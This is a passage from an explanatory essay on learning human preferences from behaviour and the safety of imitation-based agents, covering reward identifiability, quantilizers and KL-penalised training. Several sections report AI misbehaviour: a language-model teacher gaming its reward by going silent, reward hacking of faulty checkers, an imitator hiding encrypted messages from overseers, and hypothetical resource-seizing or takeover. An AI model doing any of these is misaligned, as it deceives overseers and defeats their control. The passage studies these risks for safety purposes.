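$$\frac{R_{\text{motorway}} - R_{\text{side}}}{\lambda} = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2.$$

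The same choices are consistent with a reward gap of 22 and a temperature $\lambda$ of 10, or a gap of 0.22 and a temperature of 0.1. A careless person with a strong preference therefore behaves exactly like a careful person with a weak one, and observing more trips will not distinguish them.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this problem in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. They remove the ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the reward weights in advance. The weights and the temperature then have a unique solution, provided the players don't choose completely at random and the features vary enough to tell the weights apart. In a simulated game, Virk and colleagues tested assumed sizes from a tenth of the true size to ten times it. The relative weights stayed accurate throughout, but the estimated temperature was wrong by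 the same factor as the assumed size.

The unknown scale doesn't affect how we rank one person's options. It matters when we compare people, for example to decide whose commute to improve first, or when a person is more careful in some situations than in others. Suppose our driver splits 60–40 at another junction, which gives a gap-to-temperature ratio of about 0.4. If the temperature is the same at both junctions, the first choice matters about five times as much to the driver as the second. If the driver is tired by the second junction, the second choice could matter as much as the first, or more.

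Noise can also help reveal a person's reward. If someone always takes the motorway, we learn only that they prefer it, but if they occasionally take the side streets, how often they do so also shows how strong the preference is, in units of the temperature. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) constructed a problem in *Human irrationality* where a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of several rewards they have, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour reveals it completely.

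### Can behaviour separate wants from irrationality?

Temperature describes only one way people fail to choose what they prefer. Suppose someone drives to work nine days in ten and cycles on the tenth. They may prefer driving and sometimes cycle on a whim. Or they may want to cycle every day but usually give in to comfort, in which case driving is the mistake even though they do it more often.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this problem goes. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning and biases. We see only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and have to work out both parts. Without some restriction on the planner, any reward fits any behaviour. Three extreme explanations always work:

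- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst action.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three extreme explanations. The programs for these explanations are therefore all among the shortest available. A sensible explanation is also about as simple as its reverse, because putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the program.

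They argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the extreme ones, because it must specify the size of every bias. This part of the argument is a conjecture. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about length also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

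Watching people in more environments doesn't solve the problem either, because an unrestricted planner could behave differently in each. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which we can't get from behaviour alone. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

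The argument rules out inferring what people want from behaviour and simplicity alone, not reward learning in general. Even the weak assumption that people usually don't choose what they hate would exclude the reversed explanation. But weak assumptions may not settle subtler cases, such as the reluctant driver who wants to cycle.

### What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

Most methods assume something about the planner, usually that people are optimal apart from random noise. This can mislead, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the method treats them as knowing it was closed, it will infer that they like walks. More generally, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains that an agent's behaviour only partly reveals its reward and its beliefs about the world.

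Steinhardt and Evans's main example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. They fitted two models to her choices. One assumed that she chose optimally apart from noise. The other also allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people weigh immediate costs and benefits much more heavily than those even slightly later, and so keep putting things off.

After six days of delay, the noise-only model assigned a high probability to Alice caring less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she finished on day nine, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model could fit the whole sequence only by treating a regular habit as very noisy behaviour. The model with discounting never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

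Accurate predictions don't rule out such mistakes. If someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a Boltzmann model could closely fit some short-sighted behaviour by simulated people, but that a close fit didn't ensure it recovered the true reward. A wrong model still implies a well-defined reward, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, but that reward may not be the person's own.

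### Which errors can reward learning tolerate?

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) combines and extends several of the pair's earlier papers. If people follow a Boltzmann policy, and we know the environment and the discount factor, the learned reward ranks all policies in that environment correctly, even though some of the reward stays unknown. If people act optimally, their behaviour generally reveals only which policies are best, not how the others compare.

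They then ask which mistakes about the person are harmless. If the learned reward must rank every policy correctly, the Boltzmann model can have the wrong temperature but no other error. If the reward only has to identify the best policy, the person's noise can take any form, as long as they sometimes take every action and take the best action most often. The reluctant driver doesn't meet that condition. For the model of a perfectly optimal expert, no mistake is harmless by either standard.

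Mistakes about the environment or the discount factor are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means opposite rewards and 0.5 means nearly unrelated ones. They prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however small the mistake.

A correct model can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose one commuter values a clear motorway trip at −20 and a jammed one at −50, while another listens to audiobooks and values both at −26. With jams on one day in five, the motorway is worth −26 on average to both, so they behave alike. If jams occur every other day, the motorway is worth −35 to the first commuter and still −26 to the second. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the transition probabilities allows failures like this.

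Small errors in the observed frequencies can also reverse the inferred preference. If someone is almost indifferent, one sample may show 51 motorway trips in 100 and the next 49.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof about observed frequencies relies on people who barely care about the outcome. They also cite simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of people's biases caused large errors in the reward, but better models reduced them. A follow-up, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), studies people who discount the future as Alice does.

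### Sorting people by what they want

If the spread comes from different goals, one remedy is to learn several rewards. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews methods for doing this. One, by Babes and colleagues in 2011, groups trajectories. It estimates how likely each trajectory is to belong to each group, fits a reward to each group using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps.

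Suppose the current estimates describe two equally large groups, who take the motorway 90% and 20% of the time. A driver whose only recorded trip was on the motorway has an 82% chance of belonging to the first group. For a driver who took the motorway on four out of five trips, the chance is 98%. The grouping therefore works much better with several trips per person.

Other methods use a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that lets the number of groups depend on the data. According to the review, most of these methods handle only discrete states and don't extend to large continuous problems. One study that sorted students by how they learned used 17 discrete features.

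A person's goal may also change partway through a trip, as when a driver heading home remembers to buy milk. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assumes that each step follows a Boltzmann policy under one of a fixed number of rewards. A neural network takes in observations, possibly including earlier steps, and estimates which reward applies at each step.

All of these methods attribute differences in behaviour to differences in goals. If beginners drive slowly because they find driving difficult, a method that allows only the rewards to differ will infer that beginners like driving slowly.

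### Sorting people by skill

The opposite assumption is that everyone wants the same thing but some people are better at achieving it. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each demonstrator intends the optimal action but carries out a noisy version of it. The noise is Gaussian, and less noise means more skill. The method requires a record of who gave each demonstration, but not of how skilled they are. It learns each person's noise level together with a shared reward, and gives more weight to the people who appear more skilled.

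Tangkaratt and colleagues tested VILD with ten simulated demonstrators, made by adding different amounts of noise to a trained policy. The table shows average returns:

| Task | VILD | VILD without extra weight for skill | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4,559 | 1,848 | 1,244 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 3,719 | 1,426 | 1,417 |
| Walking | 3,470 | 2,132 | 1,795 |
| Humanoid | 3,781 | 4,840 | 4,274 |

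VILD also ranked the demonstrators' skill accurately. When the noise varied over time and with the size of the action, which the model didn't assume, full VILD still beat the other methods on all four tasks, though the version without the extra weighting got worse on all of them.

This is good evidence that the method works when skill is the only difference between people. The drivers who keep to 50 or 70 km/h show what could happen when people differ in other ways. Suppose we use maximum likelihood to fit one intended speed for all the drivers and a separate noise level for each group. An intended speed of 60 would give both groups a standard deviation of about 10. The likelihood is higher if the intended speed is close to 70, with a standard deviation of about 2 for the fast drivers and 20 for the slow ones. It is equally high if the intended speed is close to 50. The model would therefore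 label one group expert and the other incompetent, but the data could not determine which group is which.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow both kinds of difference. Each person $i$ acts on the true reward weights $\theta$ plus a personal bias $\epsilon_i$, with a precision $\beta_i$ that works like one divided by the temperature. But behaviour depends only on the product $\beta_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)$, so adding any amount to $\theta$ and subtracting it from everyone's bias leaves the fit unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true weights maximise the likelihood, but other weights do too. In the driving example, the right speed could be 60 with biases of −10 and +10, or 70 with biases of −20 and 0.

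*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires a limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy, rather than a model of the noise, and keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. Suppose two drivers care about the same thing. One takes the motorway on 90% of days and side streets on the rest, and loses at most one minute a day on average by not always taking the better route. The side streets can then be at most $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$ minutes better, and the motorway at most 10 minutes better. The other driver takes the motorway on 20% of days and loses at most half a minute a day on average. This lowers the limit on the motorway's advantage from 10 minutes to $0.5/0.8 \approx 0.6$ minutes.

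Adding people can only shrink the set of rewards that satisfy the limits, and if the people vary enough, the set can become small even when nobody is close to optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which the limits almost determine the reward, while a maximum entropy model with a separate temperature for each person keeps a fixed error. But somebody has to supply correct limits, and a reward that is the same everywhere still satisfies them all.

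### People who are still learning

A person's learning can look like noise if we pool their early and late behaviour. Suppose a newcomer takes the motorway on 50% of days for ten weeks, then on 90% for the next ten. The overall split is 70–30, which implies that the motorway's reward is higher by 0.85 times the temperature. The later trips alone imply a difference of 2.2 times the temperature.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that changes in people's behaviour as they learn can help show what they prefer. For example, if two buttons each give an apple or a banana with equal probability, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so an observer can't tell from their choices which fruit they prefer. The observer can tell if the person is still learning, because learners tend to repeat a press that produced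 their favourite fruit.

One test used a simulated 5×5 grid with 25 possible rewards, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. When the method assumed that a learner's behaviour was already settled, it gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 trajectories. Assuming that someone with settled behaviour was still learning did about as much harm. But even with a moderately wrong rule for how the person learned, the method still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% in many cases.

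Learners were more informative than settled demonstrators when choices were noisy, but less informative when they were precise. All the demonstrators were simulated, so we don't yet know how well such simple learning rules describe people. Inference was worst for the earliest trajectories, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

### Evidence beyond the original demonstrations

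Changing the situation can separate explanations that otherwise look the same. If the driver with the 90–10 split starts to choose evenly when the motorway has a £3 toll, the motorway's advantage was worth £3 and the temperature was about $3/2.2 \approx £1.36$. If a 30p toll has the same effect on another driver with the same split, that driver's preference and temperature are both a tenth as large. This assumes that the toll doesn't make people choose more carefully.

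In the same way, more frequent jams would distinguish the commuter with the audiobooks from the one who hates being stuck. Skalse and Abate describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues showing that combining several environments reduces ambiguity for maximum entropy policies. This result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that people choose the same way in every environment.

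We can also ask people what they want. The reluctant driver could say that they would rather cycle, which would give us evidence we can't get from their trips. But such statements need interpreting too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which even the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

### Which part of the spread should an agent copy?

The answer depends on what the agent is for:

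| Purpose | Variation to keep | Variation to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating traffic | All of it, including mistakes, with each driver's habits kept together | None |
| Predicting one driver's next trip | That driver's own variation and its causes | Differences from other drivers |
| Driving someone home | Responses to errands and traffic reports | Missed turnings |
| Teaching a robot a task | Different methods that work, if it needs fallbacks | Poor skill, early practice and mistakes |
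| Deciding which road to improve | Differences in what people want | Differences in how carefully they choose |

A model can simulate traffic under the same conditions by copying how often each driver takes each route, without explaining why. To test a new toll, the planner needs to know whether the 30% on the side streets are indifferent between routes, afraid of the motorway or on their way to the shops, because the toll will affect each group differently.

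## Is it safe to act by sampling from human behaviour?

A traffic simulator can reproduce human crashes without hurting anyone, but a car or robot that copies people acts in the real world. It therefore matters how often the copied behaviour does harm.

### The case for imitation

If an agent's trajectories have the same distribution as a person's, the agent is as likely as the person to produce any given kind of trajectory, including a crash. An imitator of a driver who crashes once in 100,000 trips would crash at the same rate. This holds without anyone having to list the possible harms in advance or work out how bad each one is.

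Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, suggest giving very capable AI systems the similar goal of doing what a trusted person would have done after some thought. They argue that a system that achieved this would do no worse than the same person would with the system's abilities. However, the goal is hard to define. In their example, a system rewarded for finding out what the person would have done might operate on the person's brain to learn more. (A system trained only to predict a fixed set of recordings gains nothing by doing this.) Another difficulty is that imitating an engineer designing a jet engine may require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

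*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies the argument to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. A system that took total control and accepted human extinction would be a very poor imitation of any person and easy to tell apart from one, whereas more advanced imitators should imitate people better.

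This is a good reason to expect ordinary imitators to avoid extraordinary harm. The argument is weaker for a system that could take control, since no recording shows what a person would do with that power. It also depends on how closely the imitator matches people. Suppose people never take some harmful action and the agent takes it 1% of the time. Behaviour cloning minimises the KL divergence from person to agent, and this mistake adds only $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ to that divergence. The divergence from agent to person would be infinite, but behaviour cloning doesn't minimise it.

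The agent also has to see what the person sees. A driver might overtake at one opportunity in ten, but only when the road ahead is clear. An agent that can't see oncoming traffic could match that frequency by overtaking at random, but it would soon have a head-on collision.

### A robot that can't do what the person does

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano considers an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. The attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". People are bad at some of the tasks we give to machines, but Christiano doesn't think this matters much, because the agent could imitate a person who has help from other AI systems. The more serious problem is that the agent may be unable to do what the person does.

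Suppose a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only in 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over exactly as the person does. If we treat fast stacking, slow stacking and collapse as three different behaviours, a robot that always fails has a KL divergence from the person of

$$D(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{person}) = 1\times\ln\frac{1}{0.05} \approx 3.0.$$

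The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so the divergence is infinite if the robot ever does. The robot therefore matches the person most closely by failing every time.

| Robot's behaviour | KL from robot to person | Jensen–Shannon | KL if only the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | 1.19 | 3.0 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time | infinite | 1.32 | 0 |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | 1.39 | 0.05 |

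The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adversarial imitation minimises, also favours failing. The KL divergence from person to robot is infinite for all three robots because none of them ever stacks in 3 seconds, so it can't rank them.

The last column measures only whether the blocks end up stacked, not how long it takes. By that measure, the best robot stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails on purpose the other 5%. So the answer depends on what counts as the same behaviour, and the demonstrations don't determine that.

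Using the Wasserstein distance doesn't avoid the decision. Suppose the designer treats a collapse as equivalent to a delay of $c$ seconds. If the robot stacks slowly with probability $s$, up to 0.95, its distance from the person is

$$7s + c\,(0.95 - s).$$

With $c = 60$, the best choice is $s = 0.95$, which has a distance of 6.65 seconds, compared with 57 for always failing. With $c = 5$, always failing is best, with a distance of 4.75. The designer has to know how bad a collapse is compared with a delay, which is the kind of judgement the demonstrations were supposed to supply.

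We want this robot to stack slowly and successfully, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that we have no guarantee that the agent will do only what its user would do, and that we don't want one.

### Changing the goal or the demonstration

The obvious reply, which Christiano discusses, is to have the robot maximise a reward or score. It could infer from the demonstrations that the person wants the blocks stacked, and then stack them slowly every time. Or a rater could score how well each attempt reproduces the intended behaviour, perhaps giving slow stacking 8 out of 10 and a collapse 1. Christiano calls this sensible but wants to avoid the usual problems of maximisation, such as an agent exploiting errors in the score. Maximising also removes the spread of behaviour. That is welcome when it removes the collapses, which make up 5% of attempts, but a robot that could stack the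 blocks in two equally human ways might use only the one that scores slightly higher.

Another proposal, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, has the person change their behaviour so that the robot can copy it. It is a game for three players:

- Hugh, a human, must always complete the task, and otherwise tries to look like the AI.
- Arthur, the AI, tries to look like Hugh.
- Eva, another AI, tries to tell them apart.

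In the block-stacking example, Hugh would learn to take 10 seconds. Arthur could then win by stacking slowly, and would lose by knocking the pile over, because Hugh never does. Nobody has to write down a reward for stacking, and Arthur gains nothing by affecting the world in any other way. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, so Arthur has an incentive to avoid such actions.

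With this method, Arthur can learn to do something only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur won't learn to move at all. Hugh also needs to understand how Eva makes her judgements, and training takes a lot of human work. Christiano suggests involving Hugh in only a few decisions once the system is in use, chosen either at random or when another system flags a possible mistake.

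The new demonstrations also create a problem for anyone who wants to reproduce human variation. Hugh performs for Eva instead of acting naturally, so a perfect copy of his demonstrations would not vary as people ordinarily do.

### Fooling a classifier or predicting the answer

Even when the agent can do everything the person can, the training method affects which differences remain between them. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two ways to train a system that answers questions. One is adversarial training, where a distinguisher plays the same role as GAIL's classifier. The other is log-probability training, where the imitator's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer.

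A distinguisher can easily detect obvious failures. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the distinguisher only has to check the solutions. Log probability is harder to interpret, because how good a score is depends on how much people's answers vary. A score of −50 might be excellent for a long essay, which a person could have written in countless ways, but terrible for a Sudoku puzzle, which has one solution.

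However, an imitator can pass the distinguisher's test and still differ from humans in ways that the distinguisher can't detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that a distinguisher that can judge grammar but not content trains the imitator only to write grammatically. They also describe a system that draws cats and hides encrypted messages in the faintest details of its pictures, where there would otherwise be random noise. Without the key, even a much more intelligent overseer can't effectively tell such a message from noise.

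Log-probability training penalises these messages because the imitator must give high probability to the noise in the person's own pictures, and any probability it reserves for messages leaves less for that noise. The penalty is small if the messages are rare. An imitator that reserves 1% of its probability for them loses only about 0.01 in log-probability per picture, the same as for the rare harmful action earlier. Arbital's claim that this method has no problem with hidden messages is therefore too strong for rare messages.

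Calculating the log probability of a behaviour may also take far more computation than producing it. For example, someone might multiply two large secret primes and write down the product. An imitator can easily do the same with two primes of its own. But to work out how likely the person was to write a particular number, it may have to factor that number, and there is no known fast way to do that on ordinary computers. Arbital notes that there is no guarantee that behaviour which is easy to imitate is also easy to model with probabilities. Taylor and colleagues similarly point out that variational autoencoders, which learn a compressed code for each example, can efficiently imitate only processes that they can also run backwards, from the output to what produced it.

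### Sampling from the best human actions

A pure imitator does no better than the people it copies. One way to improve on them is to rank human actions by an imperfect score and sample only from the top. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called an agent that does this a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the motivation with a system told to make money on the stock market. If the system only maximises its profit, it has no reason to avoid crashing the market.

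Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Let $D(a)$ be the probability that a person takes action $a$. The designer picks a fraction $q$, ranks the actions by score, and keeps the best ones until their human probabilities add up to $q$. The agent samples from these with their human probabilities divided by $q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was for a person. If $c(a)$ is the harm from each action, and is never negative, then the agent's expected harm is

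$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

Suppose one human trade in a million would crash the market, and it is also the most profitable trade. A maximiser would pick it every time, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would pick it with probability at most 1 in 10,000. This limit holds however wrong the score is, and the designer doesn't need to know which trades are harmful.

Quantilizing narrows the spread of behaviour. If the commuter takes the motorway 70% of the time and the score slightly favours it, the agent takes it 87.5% of the time at $q = 0.8$, and always when $q$ is 0.7 or less. The remaining actions keep the same relative frequencies as in the human's behaviour, except for any on the cut-off.

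Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the score can underrate an action by only a limited amount but can overrate one by any amount. If only overrating is limited, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither is limited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the true aim was to hop as far as possible without falling. Agents trained to maximise the score did badly on the true aim in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better. Quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the third task, a pinball game. A cloned policy only approximates the top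 human actions, and errors in cloning seem to have mattered as much as the choice of $q$ in these tests.

### Rare harms add up

A one-in-a-million risk of harm is small for a single decision, but over a million independent decisions, the chance of at least one harm is $1 - (1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$. At the quantilizer's limit of one in 10,000, the chance reaches 63% after 10,000 decisions. A widely used system can make far more decisions than any one person, so it may need to be much safer than people on each decision. Copies of the same system may also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas people's mistakes are usually less closely linked.

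The limit also grows if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each of which people take 1% of the time, so people cause the disaster once in a million attempts. If each of these steps scores highest, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ takes all three every time. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the limit at 100 times the human rate instead of $100^3$ times, but the designer needs a good model of whole human plans.

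### Weighting human actions by reward

A smoother method is to maximise reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the human model, as developers do when they fine-tune language models. The best policy then multiplies each action's probability under the human model by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, where $r$ is the action's reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each action. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes it as an application of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

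An error in the reward can do more damage here than in a quantilizer. Let $\lambda = 1$, and suppose people take a harmful action once in a million times. If the action's score is 10 too high relative to other actions, its probability rises to about 2%, and if the score is 20 too high, the probability rises to 99.8%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ keeps the probability at or below 0.01% in both cases.

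In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when the penalty fails to protect against such errors. If large errors are rare enough (a *light-tailed* distribution), relaxing the penalty leads to better policies. If large errors are more common (*heavy-tailed*), some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the original model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that many real quantities are heavy-tailed and that future rewards could be too.

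The penalty also relies on the original model being safe. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies models that can earn reward for wrong answers by exploiting a faulty checker. Staying close to the original model limits how much the probability of exploiting the checker can rise or fall. This guarantees a low probability only if the original model's probability was low and the limit on divergence from that model is tight.

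Sometimes no penalty weight works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared a safe policy, one that exploited a faulty reward, and one trained on the true reward in each of four small grid worlds. It penalised policies for differing in occupancy from the safe one. In one world, no weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward first in any of ten runs, whichever divergence and type of policy the researchers used. In the other three, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from none to all. *MONA* (2025) suggests a likely reason, that distance from a safe policy may have little to do with risk. For example, a robot that puts a cup down 5 centimetres further left has barely changed its behaviour, but the cup may now miss the table.

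### Stronger play that is also more human

Board games provide some of the best evidence that a human model and a reward can be combined effectively. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started with networks that imitate human players and added a search that looks ahead for winning moves. The search also favours moves that are likely under the human model. The strength of this preference is adjustable, and it acts roughly like a KL penalty.

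Adding a moderate amount of search improved predictions of human moves. For chess players rated 1900 to 1999, accuracy rose from 53.2% with no search to 54.3%, then fell to 52.4% when the pull towards the human model became too weak. For professional Go players, it rose from 57.8% to 58.5% before falling to 57.1%. With some of the settings that improved accuracy, the method also won more than 85% of games against the human model alone. With an adjustment to how it turned search results into probabilities, the method predicted the whole distribution of human moves better, not just the most likely move.

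A plausible explanation is that people look ahead, and adding some search supplied the lookahead that the imitation network had not fully learned.

Jacob and colleagues also tested a related method on no-communication Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game. With one penalty weight, the agent predicted human moves about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight 100 times smaller, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better.

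*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) uses search only to predict human moves. The system starts with move probabilities from Maia-3, a model of human chess play, and considers the 16 most likely moves. A small network then uses a chess engine's evaluations of these moves to add a correction $\delta$ to each move's log-probability. This multiplies the move's probability by $e^{\delta}$ before rescaling, which has the same form as weighting by reward. But Carlson fitted the corrections to match recorded human moves rather than to win games.

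The engine helped most where imitation alone was weakest. On fast online games by people rated above 3000, it raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1% and cut the average negative log-probability by 18.5%. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, where Maia-3 was already a good model, the log-probability improved by less than 1%.

These results don't show how safe the approach is when the reward is wrong. In chess, winning is the actual aim, so a program that finds an unexpected way to win does no harm.

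### When the human model meets something new

A human model is least reliable in situations that don't appear in the recordings. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this unreliability can make a KL penalty fail even if the people are entirely safe.

Suppose we record a careful driver in a town without trams. The descriptions "drives carefully" and "drives carefully until the first tram appears, then races it" both fit the recordings perfectly. A Bayesian imitator gives less weight to longer descriptions but doesn't rule them out. If the second description is 20 bits longer, it gets about $2^{-20}$, or one-millionth, of the weight of the first. An agent that samples from this imitator would therefore have about a one-in-a-million chance of racing the first tram it meets.

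If we add a reward that favours racing, the agent can switch to the racing description with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about $20\ln 2 \approx 14$ nats, however long it then races. But its divergence from the real driver is infinite, because the real driver would never race.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that considers every possible program. After any event that has never happened before, there is a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and a small KL divergence from the imitator, provided the event and the reward are simple to describe. Collecting more recordings barely helps, because simple new events run out extremely slowly. Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence would be even worse, because the only actions that become more likely would be those that maximise the reward, even if the human model is perfect.

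They looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they trained the teacher with a reward for positive-sounding replies from the student. A cap of 10 or 20 nats on the KL divergence for the whole conversation kept the teacher close to the original model. The trained teachers learned to say little or nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once the conversation went silent, keeping it silent added almost no further divergence.

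If the original model matched real conversations exactly, a cap of 10 nats would allow the teacher to settle on a behaviour found in about one in 22,000 of them, since $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's worries with repeated silence. Another language model rated the original teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version. In longer conversations with the same total cap, the teachers were silent for at least as large a share of the time, so a low divergence per word gives little assurance of good behaviour.

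The experiment supports part of the theory by showing a trained agent adopting a simple behaviour to which its model of humans still gave some probability. It doesn't show that the behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, a claim the proof also uses. The behaviour in the experiment, a teacher staying silent, is also far from a disaster.

### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious human model. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives the commuter's two routes probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The cautious probabilities are 60% and 30%, and the agent asks a person what to do in the remaining 10% of cases. If one model predicts that the driver always waits for a tram and another predicts that the driver always races it, both probabilities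 are zero and the agent always asks.

As long as the set contains an accurate model of the person, the cautious model never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A limit on the agent's divergence from the cautious model is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on its divergence from the person. So if the person would never race a tram, the agent won't either. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a similar result for an imitator without an added reward. Events that would be unlikely if the person were acting have a limited probability when the imitator acts, and the imitator asks for help less and less often.

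The guarantee applies to an imitator that nobody can compute, and Cohen and colleagues don't know of a practical version they would trust where catastrophes are possible. A looser definition of "plausible" makes the set of plausible models more likely to include an accurate one, but the agent then has to ask for help more often.

One can also make the reward cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a language model's reward not to overrate unfamiliar answers. In its experiments, the policy did much better with a KL penalty than without one when the reward was learned in the ordinary way, but no longer needed the penalty when the reward was cautious. This avoids relying on the human model as a safeguard, but without the penalty nothing in the objective preserves the spread of human behaviour.

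### Could an imitator learn to plan too well?

David Krueger raised a different doubt in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* in 2019. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model trained to imitate them should learn something like a planning process, though probably not exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan a few weeks ahead, while the model learns to plan with no time limit. It could then pursue its goals in ways no person would, such as seizing resources. Krueger was very unsure how much this matters. He noted that mistakes in the copy might be harmless, and that designers could choose models less able to plan.

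Cohen and Hutter reply that a model must explain all of its training data. People are often hurried, lazy or wrong, and even their most careful work looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result. A model that attributes most actions to ordinary human planning and a few to perfect planning would be needlessly complicated. Cohen and Hutter also answer five other arguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour. One is that an imitator might write a story about a superintelligent machine and then act it out. They reply that a human author, or a good imitation of one, can describe such a machine taking over a fictional world but can't write a plan that would work in the real one.

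Given their reply, an imitator is unlikely to adopt an unlimited planner as its main explanation of what people do. The tram example shows why the imitator might still give that explanation a little weight in situations the recordings don't cover. An agent that only samples would rarely act on that explanation, but also training the agent to maximise a reward could make it do so often, as happened with the silent teacher.
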